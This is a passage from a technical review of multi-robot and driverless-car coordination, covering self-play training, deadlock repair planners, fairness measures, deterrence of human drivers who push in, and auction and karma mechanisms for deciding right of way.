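When several robots learn in the same simulation, each one faces others whose behaviour keeps changing, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. This doesn't happen with only one learner, because the rest of the simulation follows fixed rules.

Two robots that learn at the same time can keep changing their behaviour in response to each other. Consider a doorway game with a penalty of 0 for passing first, 1 for passing second, 2 if both wait and 10 for a collision. If B goes 10% of the time, A's average penalty is 1.0 for going and 1.9 for waiting, so training makes A go more often. B learns from the same kind of meeting and also goes more often. Once each goes half the time, the average penalty is 5 for going and 1.5 for waiting, so training makes both more cautious again. Chandra and colleagues note that a policy may never settle when each robot adapts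 to behaviour the other has already changed, and they treat this strong interdependence as the sign of a social mini-game.

A common remedy for unstable training is to train the robots together but let them act separately. During training, an extra network called a critic estimates future rewards from information about all the robots, so changes in one robot's behaviour no longer look like random changes in another's results. After training, the designers drop the critic, and each robot acts on its own observations. Li and colleagues, whose agents learn without such a critic, list the resulting instability as a weakness and plan to try this approach.

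The critic makes training steadier, but robots don't have it when they meet at a real doorway. Many systems also give every robot a copy of the same network. If the copies always choose the action with the highest score, the impossibility proof for identical machines applies to them, and a perfectly symmetrical meeting stays symmetrical. A policy that samples its actions from learned probabilities can break the tie.

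### Driving learned by self-play

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to driving on a larger scale than ever before, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

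The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each. A single network with 6 million parameters controlled every agent. The program varied the reward weights from agent to agent, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Each agent could observe the positions and speeds of nearby agents, but not their goals or reward weights.

The paper follows the policy's progress at a bottleneck where obstructions force several motorway lanes to merge into one. The researchers ran the scene 100 times at each of several stages of training:

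| Training steps | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Cars can merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All cars get through without incident |

The cars needed about a hundred times as much experience to learn to get everyone through as to learn to avoid collisions. In a harder scene, where three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, they became reliable only after a trillion steps.

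The finished policy, which used no human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on three outside tests: CARLA, with hand-designed traffic, and nuPlan and Waymax, with scenes from recorded driving. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In CARLA, a third of its infractions were gridlocks that the researchers blamed on the simulator's traffic. That is a reasonable way to judge the driver, but a car blocked by other traffic still doesn't reach its goal.

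In traffic made up of its own copies, the policy also drove more than 3 million km between incidents. This is weak evidence of how it would handle other drivers.

In a smaller effort in 2026, Sisask and colleagues trained two policies of about 600,000 parameters on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor and gathered 57 or 630 years of driving experience, depending on the network's design. On one set of CARLA routes they scored about 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93. The car became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In one typical case, it tried to pass a vehicle in front of it while another came the other way. Both cars braked in time but then did nothing to clear the road.

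The researchers also blame some blockages on tight turns unlike those on the training map. Their tests used the highest value of every penalty, which may also have made the car more hesitant. The new policies were smaller and had far less experience than GIGAFLOW's, so the gap doesn't show which difference mattered most.

Other work removes some of GIGAFLOW's simplifications. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from images, whereas earlier self-play drivers were given lists of positions and speeds.

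### Habits that strangers lack

Policies that learn together can settle on any convention that works for the group, even one that nobody else uses. Sisask and colleagues found a clear case when they set up 63 meetings between two copies of their policy, with one car on a main road and the other behind a stop line on a side road. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed.

There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the meetings, although it had the right of way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from both cars, the order changed in only one of the 63 meetings. The copies reliably settled who went first, and the outcome hardly depended on the road markings.

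One of these cars may meet a driver who follows the traffic rules. If the car is on the main road and slows to let the driver go, both may wait. If it is on the side road and expects the driver to slow down, both may go at once. More generally, *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy that has learned only to maximise its reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how a self-play policy performs in unfamiliar traffic. They selected 1,000 difficult scenes from recorded driving, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The planner under test drove one car, and the researchers varied what controlled the other cars. The planner scored zero on a scene if its car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal, and otherwise scored up to 100 for comfort, alignment and staying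 centred in the lane.

| Planner under test | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Replayed human traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| Planner that imitates human drivers (SMART) | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 10.0 |

The rule-based cars follow their lanes and keep a distance from the car ahead. The cautious cars also learned by self-play, but with adjustable reward weights that the researchers set for careful driving.

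The self-play policy scored 24% lower among rule-based cars and 38% lower among replayed human drivers than it did in self-play traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners. But the rule-based planner, which never trained with any partners, also lost 18% and 29%, so the self-play traffic was probably easier for any planner. If the self-play policy had lost only those shares, it would have scored about 49 and 42. By this rough estimate, unfamiliar partners account for 4 or 5 points of the drop. Replayed cars also can't react, so no planner could have negotiated with them.

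The planner that imitates people did best when the drivers around it were replayed from human recordings, and there it roughly matched the self-play policy. Several methods therefore combine self-play with human data. *SPACeR* rewards a policy for acting like a model trained on human driving. An older method penalises departures from recorded behaviour, but *TerraZero* objects that this ties the policy to whatever the recordings contain.

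Two differences may explain why GIGAFLOW's good results in unfamiliar traffic seem to contradict this experiment. The self-play policy in the table learned with one simple reward, while GIGAFLOW's partners had widely varying rewards. GIGAFLOW's tests also required less negotiation. Distelzweig and colleagues show that on nuPlan, one of those tests, a planner can do well by following its lane, comparing 15 possible speeds and checking for collisions.

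A hybrid of the two uses the rule-based planner by default and switches to the self-play policy when every rule-based option would crash, leave the road or make no progress. It scored 74.0 in self-play traffic and 52.4 among replayed human drivers, better than either part alone. Among cautious cars it scored 39.1, about the same as the self-play policy.

### Handing a jam to a joint planner

The *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework* combines the two kinds of method the other way round, with a joint planner that takes over from the learned policy only when robots jam. Any one of three triggers can call it in:

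- **Slowness.** A robot's average speed over the last few steps is low, and a neighbour is also slow and making no progress towards its target.
- **No new waypoint.** The robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
- **Risk.** Two robots are each other's most urgent predicted collision, and the predicted time or distance is below a limit.

Two robots that creep towards each other ever more slowly, like the ORCA robots in the 1.1 m doorway, would not set off the slowness trigger because each still makes slight progress, but they would eventually set off the waypoint trigger. To limit false alarms, the system ignores robots that have just started, are close to their target or have recently triggered a repair.

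The repair then runs as follows:

1. The system forms a group from the robot that set off the trigger and the neighbours within its sensing range. It freezes the membership for a set number of steps so that robots don't keep joining and leaving.
2. It lays a small grid over the area around them. Each robot's nearest cell is its start, and the cell nearest its current waypoint is its local goal.
3. A planner called Push-and-Rotate finds a joint plan by pushing robots into empty cells, swapping pairs and rotating groups around loops.
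4. Each robot receives its part of the plan as a short list of closely spaced waypoints. The learned policy follows them at reduced speed and still avoids collisions.
5. When the lists run out, the robots return to their original waypoints.

The paper proves that this clears the jam in a finite number of steps if the local problem has a solution and each connected part of the grid has at least two empty cells. The proof assumes that the learned policy, which does the driving, can follow the waypoints.

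Li and colleagues add a similar repair to their grid-based agents. An agent counts as deadlocked if its position at each of the last two steps matches its position two steps earlier. This test catches agents that stand still or move back and forth between two cells, but not those that circle a block of four. When a deadlocked agent's neighbours have all deadlocked or arrived, an expert planner called ODrM* plans paths for the group on a small local map. The agents then return to their learned policy.

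The table gives the share of runs that succeeded with and without the repair.

| Scene | Agents | Learned policy alone | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, 1.5 m wide | 4 | 15.6% | 100% |
| | 6 | 48.0% | 98.4% |
| | 8 | 39.3% | 95.5% |
| Corridor, 5 m long and 1.5 m wide | 4 | 8.8% | 100% |
| | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| PC2P, random 80 × 80 grid | 256 | 67% | 77% |
| PC2P, random 120 × 120 grid | 512 | 42% | 56% |

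The doorway and corridor figures are reported as coming from 100 runs each, but 100 runs cannot produce a rate such as 15.63%, so some of the samples were probably smaller. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance. The robots started in symmetrical positions and had to swap sides, which is about the hardest case for robots whose policy gives them no way to agree on who goes first.

The gain in PC2P is smaller, perhaps because its agents already exchange messages and its maps offer more ways around a jam. With 512 agents, a single agent that remains stuck is also enough to make the run fail. Li and colleagues found that the repair mattered more as maps became more crowded.

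The repair works because it brings back a small, temporary coordinator. During the manoeuvre, the robots in the group have to share their positions and current waypoints and follow one plan instead of deciding for themselves. A robot from another company that doesn't take part would therefore be an obstacle that may move at any time.

This approach also works without learning. Chandra and colleagues report that ORCA-MAPF, which combines ORCA with the same kind of local planner, raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests. The similar gain suggests that most of the improvement comes from the joint plan, regardless of what controls the robots between jams.

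### Learned and designed methods in the same scenes

Direct comparisons between learned and designed methods are mostly small. *Decentralized Social Navigation with Non-Cooperative Robots via Bi-Level Optimization* (2023) compared them using 3 to 10 simulated robots at a doorway and an intersection. The best known of the learned methods is CADRL, short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates.

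| Method | Doorway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Designed planner with a priority order | 76% | 96% |
| Learned policy with rewards for forming a queue | 44% | 56% |
| CADRL | 32% | 20% |
| CADRL with a memory network | 0% | 28% |
| Designed planner without a priority order | 4% | 16% |

An agreed order mattered more than whether a method was learned. The designed planner was the best method with an order and nearly the worst without one, and the best learned policy was the one whose rewards encouraged queueing. CADRL had no collisions at the doorway, but according to the paper, such low rates arose because most runs ended in deadlock and timed out. The training reward included a penalty of 100,000 for each robot that had not reached its goal when the whole group stalled, compared with 10 for a collision.

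These results are weak evidence of what learning can do now. The learned policies trained for 1.25 million steps, about a millionth of GIGAFLOW's total. GIGAFLOW's cars still crashed at their bottleneck after 100 million steps. The designed planner also had help from an auction program that collected the robots' bids and set the order.

Müller compared learned policies with rule-based deadlock handling for warehouse robots, using grid layouts and a production simulation. Policies that were trained together but acted separately did better in complex, congested layouts. Where robots had plenty of room, rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

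The benchmark section of the survey by Chandra and colleagues sets one learned method beside four designed or hybrid ones in doorways, hallways and intersections. It describes their strengths and weaknesses as follows:

| Method | How it deals with a conflict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CADRL | A policy trained in advance reacts to any number of neighbours | No formal guarantee against collisions |
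| Right-hand rule | Robots yield in clockwise order, and a safety filter prevents collisions | Can be unfair and lead to longer routes |
| Auction | Bids set the order, and robots later in the order slow down | Some robots take longer to arrive |
| IMPC-DR | Each robot plans inside its own share of the floor and adjusts when it detects a coming deadlock | Needs local communication, and its guarantee holds only under certain conditions |
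| ORCA-MAPF | Robots use ORCA until they jam, then solve a shared local problem | Robots have to share their states during a jam |

These methods assume different amounts of shared information, so a simple ranking would be misleading. For example, the survey lists ORCA-MAPF among the methods without communication, even though its robots exchange their states when they jam.

Chandra and colleagues recommend preventing deadlocks rather than resolving them, because prevention interrupts the robots less. For learned policies in tight spaces, however, the available results favor resolving them. GIGAFLOW's cars needed 100 billion training steps to merge reliably with copies of themselves, while a local planner, without retraining, got robots through a corridor where their learned policy had almost always failed.

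## Sharing the cost of yielding: fairness measures, turn-taking and auctions

A method that gets every robot through the doorway can still make the same robot wait each time. Suppose robots A and B meet there ten times, and whichever yields loses 1 second. If a fixed priority makes B yield every time, B loses 10 seconds and A loses none. If they alternate, each loses 5 seconds, and the total is still 10 seconds.

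### How evenly the delay falls

The usual way to score such a split comes from computer networks. Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed an index that works for any shared resource and doesn't depend on how much of it there is. For amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Jain's index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

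It equals 1 if everyone has the same amount and $1/n$ if one agent has everything, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes. For the ten meetings,

$$J_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{10^2}{2\,(10^2 + 0^2)} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad J_{\text{alternating}} = \frac{10^2}{2\,(5^2 + 5^2)} = 1$$

so the fixed priority gets the lowest score possible for two robots. A coin toss at each meeting gives an exactly even split only 25% of the time, but about two times in three the split is 6 to 4 or better, which scores at least 0.96.

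The index also distinguishes between two outcomes with the same total delay. If a lone robot yields to a stream of 60 others, it has all 60 seconds of delay and the index is 1/61, or 0.016. If it goes first and delays each of the others by 1 second, the index is 0.98.

However, a high score can hide waste, since the index would still be 1 if both robots lost 10 seconds. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) makes the general point that an allocation with the best possible index may still allow one agent to gain without making any other worse off. The score also depends on which quantity the designer measures. If each of the ten trips takes 10 seconds alone, the fixed priority gives total travel times of 110 seconds for B and 100 for the other robot. Jain's index for those times is 0.998, although B did all the waiting.

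The index also doesn't depend on the order of turns. If B yields five times in a row and then A yields five times, the score is 1, the same as for strict alternation. But if the robots stop meeting halfway through, B has lost 5 seconds and A none. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of measures that account for order. The test is a game in which several agents compete for one prize. An agent that reaches it alone gets the full reward. If some but not all of the agents arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The benchmark is perfect alternation, in which each agent wins once per cycle.

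The researchers trained simple learning agents on this game in groups of 2 to 10. Conventional reward fairness often exceeded 0.9, but the trained agents took turns less well than agents acting at random on all six of the new measures, scoring up to 92% lower on the harshest one. These learners are far simpler than a modern driving policy, so the result is little evidence of how well robots can learn to take turns. It does show that a conventional fairness score above 0.9 is poor evidence that agents have learned to do so.

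### When two fair plans differ

Seconds may not matter equally to everyone. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, define an agent's welfare as the value it gets from reaching its goal minus the cost of the time it takes. They then use three definitions of fairness:

- **Envy-freeness** limits how far apart any two agents' welfares may be. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, every pair must satisfy $|W_i - W_j| \le \varepsilon$. (Economists usually mean something else by the term, namely that no agent would rather have another's share.)
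- **Max-min fairness** picks the plan in which the worst-off agent has the highest welfare.
- **Proportional fairness** looks at percentages. A plan is proportionally fair if a switch to any other plan would change the agents' welfares by percentages that add up to zero or less.

Suppose A loses 1 point for each second of delay and B loses 3, and each robot would earn 30 points over the ten meetings if it never had to wait. The table compares three plans. Its last column gives the fairness score, explained below, from the survey by Chandra and colleagues.

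| A yields | Delay of A and B | Welfare of A and B | Jain's index of the delays | Survey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times of 10 | 5 s, 5 s | 25, 15 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 8 times of 10 | 8 s, 2 s | 22, 24 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 10 times of 10 | 10 s, 0 s | 20, 30 | 0.5 | 1 |

Jain's index is highest when the robots take equal turns. Max-min fairness selects the plan in which A yields eight times, because no other plan leaves the worse-off robot with as much as 22 points. That plan is not proportionally fair. Having A yield every time instead would take away 2 of A's 22 points (9%) and add 6 to B's 24 (25%). Proportional fairness therefore selects the plan in which A yields every time, which also gives the highest total.

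The survey's score measures something different again. It first finds the cooperative optimum, the plan that maximises the sum of all agents' rewards, with larger weights for agents such as emergency vehicles. An agent's shortfall is the difference between its reward and its reward in the optimum, as a fraction of the latter, and the score is 1 minus the average shortfall:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\left|R^i(\pi^\star) - R^i(\pi)\right|}{\left|R^i(\pi^\star)\right|}$$

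Here $\pi$ is what the agents did and $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. With welfare as the reward and equal weights, the score ranks the three plans in the opposite order to Jain's index. It measures how closely agents follow the most efficient plan, so it gives the maximum score to a plan in which one robot always waits. If a second of delay were equally bad for both robots, every passing order would be equally efficient, and the score would depend on which order the solver happened to return as the optimum.

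Chandra and colleagues also define an influence score, which measures how much an agent disturbs the others. The evaluator removes the agent, solves the scene again, and adds up how much the other agents' control commands change. At the doorway, robot A, which goes first, has a positive score, and robot B, which waits, has a score of zero because removing it changes nothing for A. A's score depends on how B yields as well as on how long B waits. If the commands are accelerations, A's score increases by 0.4 when B slows from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s for 5 seconds and by 2 when B stops completely, even though B's delay can be 1 second in both cases.

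Before fairness measurements are of much use, a designer has to decide whether fairness means equal waiting, protection for the worst-off or respect for urgency, because that choice can't be calculated.

### Priorities that change

A fixed priority can be made fairer by letting it rise while an agent waits, as PIBT does on a grid. The priority can also include urgency. For example, if a robot's priority is its urgency, from 0 to 5, plus the number of seconds it has waited, the lone robot at the doorway outranks every new arrival after at most 6 seconds. This holds even if its own errand has urgency 0 and all the others have urgency 5.

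Singh and Chandra (2025), in *FACA*, let robots renegotiate their urgency as they go. When a robot predicts that it will pass too close to another, two things happen at once:

1. The two robots exchange messages written by a language model, GPT-4o mini, about their missions. They stop when they agree on whose task matters more, and update their priorities.
2. Each robot steers around the other. A force pushes it sideways, at right angles to the line between them, so that two equal robots circle each other like cars on a roundabout. The lower-priority robot gets a stronger push and makes the larger detour.

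In one example, a robot carrying an unstable patient is 3.1 km from a hospital, and another carrying equipment for emergency surgery is 5.8 km away. Both first claim top priority. After comparing distances, the second robot gives way.

In simulations, four or eight robots had to cross a circular arena 100 m wide, and their priorities changed partway through. In 100 runs with the dialogue, the robots always arrived in the order of their final priorities, and without it they never did. However, robots without the dialogue had no way to learn the new priorities, and four robots arriving in random order would match the final priorities only about 4% of the time. A message containing a single number might have worked as well as a conversation.

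The dialogue had mixed effects on speed. The table gives the time in seconds to reach the goal through a small gap in a wall, for FACA and for two older planners with the same dialogue added.

| Planner | Robots | Without dialogue | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | 4 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| | 8 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Planner that looks a short time ahead | 4 | 4.76 | 7.92 |
| | 8 | 7.78 | 10.51 |
| Standard attraction and repulsion forces | 4 | 12.50 | 9.80 |
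| | 8 | 12.50 | 12.43 |

For FACA itself, the difference is less than 5%. The paper reports that dialogue made robots more than three times as fast in open space, and it is hard to see why dialogue would help so much there and hardly at all at a gap.

Under FACA, fairness means that the robot with the higher priority arrives first. A robot whose missions always have low priority would lose out every time. The method also assumes that robots describe their missions honestly, but a delivery company would have a reason to exaggerate the urgency of its parcels.

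### Fairness as part of the reward

Learned policies can get a fairness term in training. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that spread out over a set of goals, one agent to each, and wanted the distances travelled to be similar. Their measure is the average distance divided by the standard deviation, $\mu/\sigma$, with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. During training, every agent receives an extra reward that rises with this number and then levels off:

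$$R_{\text{fair}} = \lambda \tanh\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma} - \tau_0\right)$$

The designer sets $\lambda$ and $\tau_0$. At every training step, a central program matches agents to goals, and each agent earns more reward the closer it is to its assigned goal. The researchers compared random matching, matching that minimises the total distance, and matching that minimises the longest distance any agent has to travel. After training, the agents chose their goals without the program, using local observations and messages from their neighbours.

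They trained with three agents and tested with 3 to 10, over 100 episodes. The policy trained with the last kind of matching and the fairness reward scored on average 21% higher on fairness than the policy trained for the shortest total distance, and its agents travelled 7% further. It also scored 5% higher on fairness and 14% higher on efficiency than the policy trained with random matches.

Expressing the gain as a percentage increase in $\mu/\sigma$ makes it look larger than it is. Jain's index is $J = F^2/(1+F^2)$, where $F$ is now $\mu/\sigma$. In one example episode, $F$ was 78% higher for the fair policy than for the efficient one (6.14 against 3.45), but Jain's index of the distances rose only from 0.92 to 0.97. The total distance rose by 5%. The randomly trained policy had the highest $F$ in that episode, at 6.50, although one of its three agents never reached a goal.

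The task has no passing order, so it is only indirect evidence about doorways. But delay could replace distance in the same formula. The episode also shows why a fairness reward must be combined with a strong reward for arriving, since agents that all do equally badly are perfectly fair by this measure.

### Taking advantage of an agent that yields

So far the other agents have been passive. If B learns that A always yields, B's best response is to go first every time, since it loses nothing by doing so. Making a robot more considerate may therefore only teach others to push in front of it.

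Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured this with a game much like the doorway. A person and a simulated driverless car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever starts closer has the right of way. Online participants played 20 rounds, each paying 13 cents minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In the control group, the car was always cautious and would reverse off the bridge if the person drove onto it.

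Of the 18 people in the control group, 16 pushed in more than once and the other two never did. One wrote that the car was "completely submissive", so they did whatever was in their own interest. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% thought the car drove fairly.

In the other group, the car's behaviour depended on the previous round. If the person had respected the right of way, the car drove cautiously. If the person had pushed in, the car took the bridge first and crawled along it for about 18 seconds, which left the person with at most 2 cents. Cooper and colleagues computed this policy to earn the car as much as possible while keeping even a person who responds optimally to that limit. Of the 31 people who pushed in at least once, 14 never did it again and 17 did. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference from the control group (p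 = 0.0016). The car also sounded its horn when it detected a violation and throughout the punishment, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the noise.

A game played for cents may exaggerate how readily people push in, since nobody can get hurt. Evidence from real roads is weaker but points the same way. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo's driverless cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 m in the 706 cases in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in the 3,172 in front of a human driver. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, it was 7.51 m against 9.25 m.

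Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that won't contest the gap, or they may have noticed that it brakes reliably and judged, correctly, that a smaller gap is safe. Two of their other findings fit the second explanation better. Gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of a Waymo (9.1% of cases) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, so the gap was usually growing. The researchers acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to leave more room may affect the result.

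Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that people in a driving simulator drove significantly differently depending on whether a driverless car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. An agent's habits can change what others do around it, even if the motive is unclear.

A can discourage B from pushing in by sometimes refusing to yield. In the doorway game, the mixed equilibrium implies that B no longer gains by pushing in once A goes more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%. This works only if A is willing to crash. A driverless car can't make that threat, and Cooper and colleagues replaced it with lost time in the next round.

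Their method works only if the same drivers meet again and the car can recognise the other driver. Neighbours in a narrow street may meet daily, but on most roads two drivers rarely meet twice. A car that blocks a bridge for 18 seconds to punish another driver also delays everybody behind that driver. If the car mistook one vehicle for another, it would punish the wrong driver.

### A second-price auction at the doorway

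Another approach makes going first cost something every time. In an auction for the right of way, each robot bids for the first place. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a second's delay costs A 3 and B 1:

1. A and B send their bids to an auctioneer without seeing each other's. If they are honest, A bids 3 and B bids 1.
2. A has the higher bid and goes first.
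3. A pays the auctioneer 1, which is exactly what its going first costs B.
4. B waits 1 second, which costs it 1, and pays nothing.

A has spent 1 to avoid a loss of 3. The table shows what happens if one robot lies while the other is honest.

| Bid | Result | Cost to the robot that made the bid |
|---|---|---|
| A bids 3 (honest) | Goes first, pays 1 | 1 |
| A bids 10 | Goes first, pays 1 | 1 |
| A bids 0.5 | Waits | 3 |
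| B bids 1 (honest) | Waits | 1 |
| B bids 2 | Waits | 1 |
| B bids 4 | Goes first, pays 3 | 3 |

A robot gains nothing by misreporting its cost of delay. Its own bid decides only whether it wins, because the winner pays the other robot's bid. Winning is worthwhile when that price is lower than the robot's cost of delay, and an honest bid wins in exactly those cases.

The argument fails if the payment goes to the loser. B could then bid 2.9, still lose, and collect 2.9 from A instead of 1. Paying the loser is attractive, though, because it compensates the loser for waiting. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) cites an earlier mechanism in which winners pay losers for priority.

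### Auctions for more than two robots

Chandra, Maligi and colleagues (2022), in *SOCIALMAPF*, extended the idea to groups of robots on a grid. Each robot steps towards its goal. If two want the same cell and one of them has another suitable cell to move to, it takes that. Otherwise everyone involved bids, and the robots go in order of their bids. A robot with a higher private value $v$ gains more from arriving early, and the reward for going on turn $q$ is $v\,\alpha_q$, where $\alpha_q$ is smaller for later turns. The robot on turn $q$ pays

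$$h = \sum_{j \ge q} b_{j+1}\,(\alpha_j - \alpha_{j+1})$$

which adds up what everyone behind it loses by going one place later. The bid after the last robot's counts as zero.

For example, suppose going first is worth 3, 2 and 1 to three robots, and the second and third turns are worth 1/2 and 1/3 as much to each. If all three bid their true values, the first robot pays $2 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac16 = 1.17$ and keeps $3 - 1.17 = 1.83$. If it bid 1.5 instead, it would go second, pay only 0.17 and keep 1.33.

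In simulated doorways, hallways and intersections with 4 to 50 robots, over 100 trials per setting, the auction planner had no collisions. At the intersection, a standard optimal planner had up to 50 collisions, and a variant that breaks ties at random had up to 20. Both usually ran out of time with more than four robots. The comparison was uneven because the researchers simulated the robots' hidden urgency by adding random errors to the standard planners' costs and letting robots move several cells at once. The results show that a planner can fail when it doesn't know the robots' intentions, and an auction is one way to learn them. The robots paid in an imaginary digital currency, and the researchers chose their values arbitrarily.

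### Strategyproof planning for thousands of agents

A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that the proof that SOCIALMAPF is strategyproof covers only robots that look no further than their next move. Suppose a delay costs robot A 1.5 and robot B 1. B has a short cut, so if A wins the first doorway, the two meet again at a second. If A bids honestly, it pays 1 at each doorway, for a total of 2. If A bids low at the first, it waits once and B is gone before A reaches the second, so A's total cost is 1.5 instead of 2.

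Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by planning whole paths at once. Each agent reports how much it values arriving and how much it loses with each time step. The planner picks the set of paths with the highest total welfare, and each agent pays the amount of welfare the others lose because of its presence. At the doorway, these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments are the same as in the second-price auction.

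The payments guarantee honesty only if the planner really finds the best plan, which takes too long for large groups. Fast planners that settle for a good plan usually break the guarantee, because an agent's report can affect which plans they look at. Friedrich and colleagues' solution is to fix the list of candidate plans before anyone reports, and choose the best plan on it. Three mechanisms follow:

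- Payment-CBS searches for the best plan of all.
- Exhaustive-PBS resolves each conflict both ways, with either agent having priority over the other, and compares all the resulting plans.
- Monte-Carlo prioritised planning (MCPP) draws 100 random priority orders, plans the agents' paths one after another in each order, and keeps the plan with the highest welfare.

The first two could handle only much smaller groups within the time limit of 60 to 90 minutes. MCPP solved every test problem on some three-dimensional maps with thousands of agents, and its plans had higher welfare than those from a single random order. The single random order represents first come, first served, the rule the European Union uses for drone traffic. The size of the improvement depended on how widely the agents' costs differed. Ten agents can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so 100 random orders are unlikely to include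 the best one.

In a test with 1,810 agents, nearly all payments were zero or very small. The researchers conclude that agents rarely make each other much worse off in that setting. The payments may also be small partly because of how MCPP calculates them. To save time, it calculates how the others would have fared without an agent while leaving that agent's path in place, so the payment doesn't include the effect of the space that path takes up.

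Anand and colleagues object to this work because maximising total welfare can leave large differences between agents. Their planners list the conflict-free plans, discard those that fail tests for envy-freeness, max-min fairness and proportional fairness, and return the best of the rest. The faster version took under 0.04 seconds on small maps and up to 3 seconds on crowded ones, while the slower one took between 0.6 and 92 seconds on the maps that were hardest for it. Sometimes no plan can pass all three tests. In the ten meetings at the doorway, only the plan in which A yields eight times passes the max-min test, and only the one in which A yields every time passes the proportional fairness test, so no plan would remain even with a loose limit on envy.

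Anand and colleagues also give a proof that their version, which uses a different payment rule, is strategyproof. But the fairness tests use the agents' reported costs, so an agent can change the list of plans by lying. Friedrich and colleagues fixed their list in advance to prevent this, and the newer proof doesn't address it convincingly.

### Who runs the auction, and who can afford to win

An auction brings back some of the central authority that independent robots lack, because somebody has to collect the bids, announce the order and take the money. The winner of a second-price auction pays the highest losing bid but can't check it, so a dishonest auctioneer could overstate it. If one of the competing companies ran the auction, the others would have good reason to worry about that.

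Bidding also favors richer agents, since a wealthy owner may bid more to save a second than a poor one can bid to reach a hospital. If A's owner puts a higher money value on delay at every meeting, A wins all ten, and Jain's index for the delays is again 0.5.

Several researchers therefore replace money with credits called karma, which nobody can buy. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) summarises the idea as "If I give in now, I will be rewarded in the future." Agents bid credits, and the credits the winner gives up go to the other agents. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), which applies karma to intersections, stresses that the total number of credits stays constant and that wealth gives no advantage.

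Suppose robots A and B start with 5 credits each, and at every meeting the winner pays the loser 1. Neither can get more than five turns ahead, because it would have no credits left to bid. After ten meetings the most uneven split is 7 to 3, which gives a Jain's index of 0.86. Each robot's balance keeps track of past turns, and robots don't have to recognise each other to use it.

Agents can also save credits for urgent situations. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), a car in a hurry bids 6 and goes ahead of another that has 9 credits but bids 3. Unlike a strict rotation, karma can therefore account for urgency as well as past waiting.

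The drawback is that bidding becomes more complicated. In *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), winners pay the highest losing bid and the mechanism shares the payments among the agents, so each agent has to weigh its current urgency against unknown future needs. The 2022 paper finds that karma gives efficient and fair results among similar agents if they take the future into account. A visiting car that won't return has no reason to save karma, and a company that could open new accounts would have no reason to yield.

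A strategyproof auction removes a robot's own reason to misstate its cost, but A and B could still agree beforehand that B will bid zero, so that A goes first for free and shares the saving with B. A robot could also lose the auction and drive through anyway. Preventing either takes someone who can identify the vehicles and penalise their owners.

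## Deadlocks between driverless taxis on public roads

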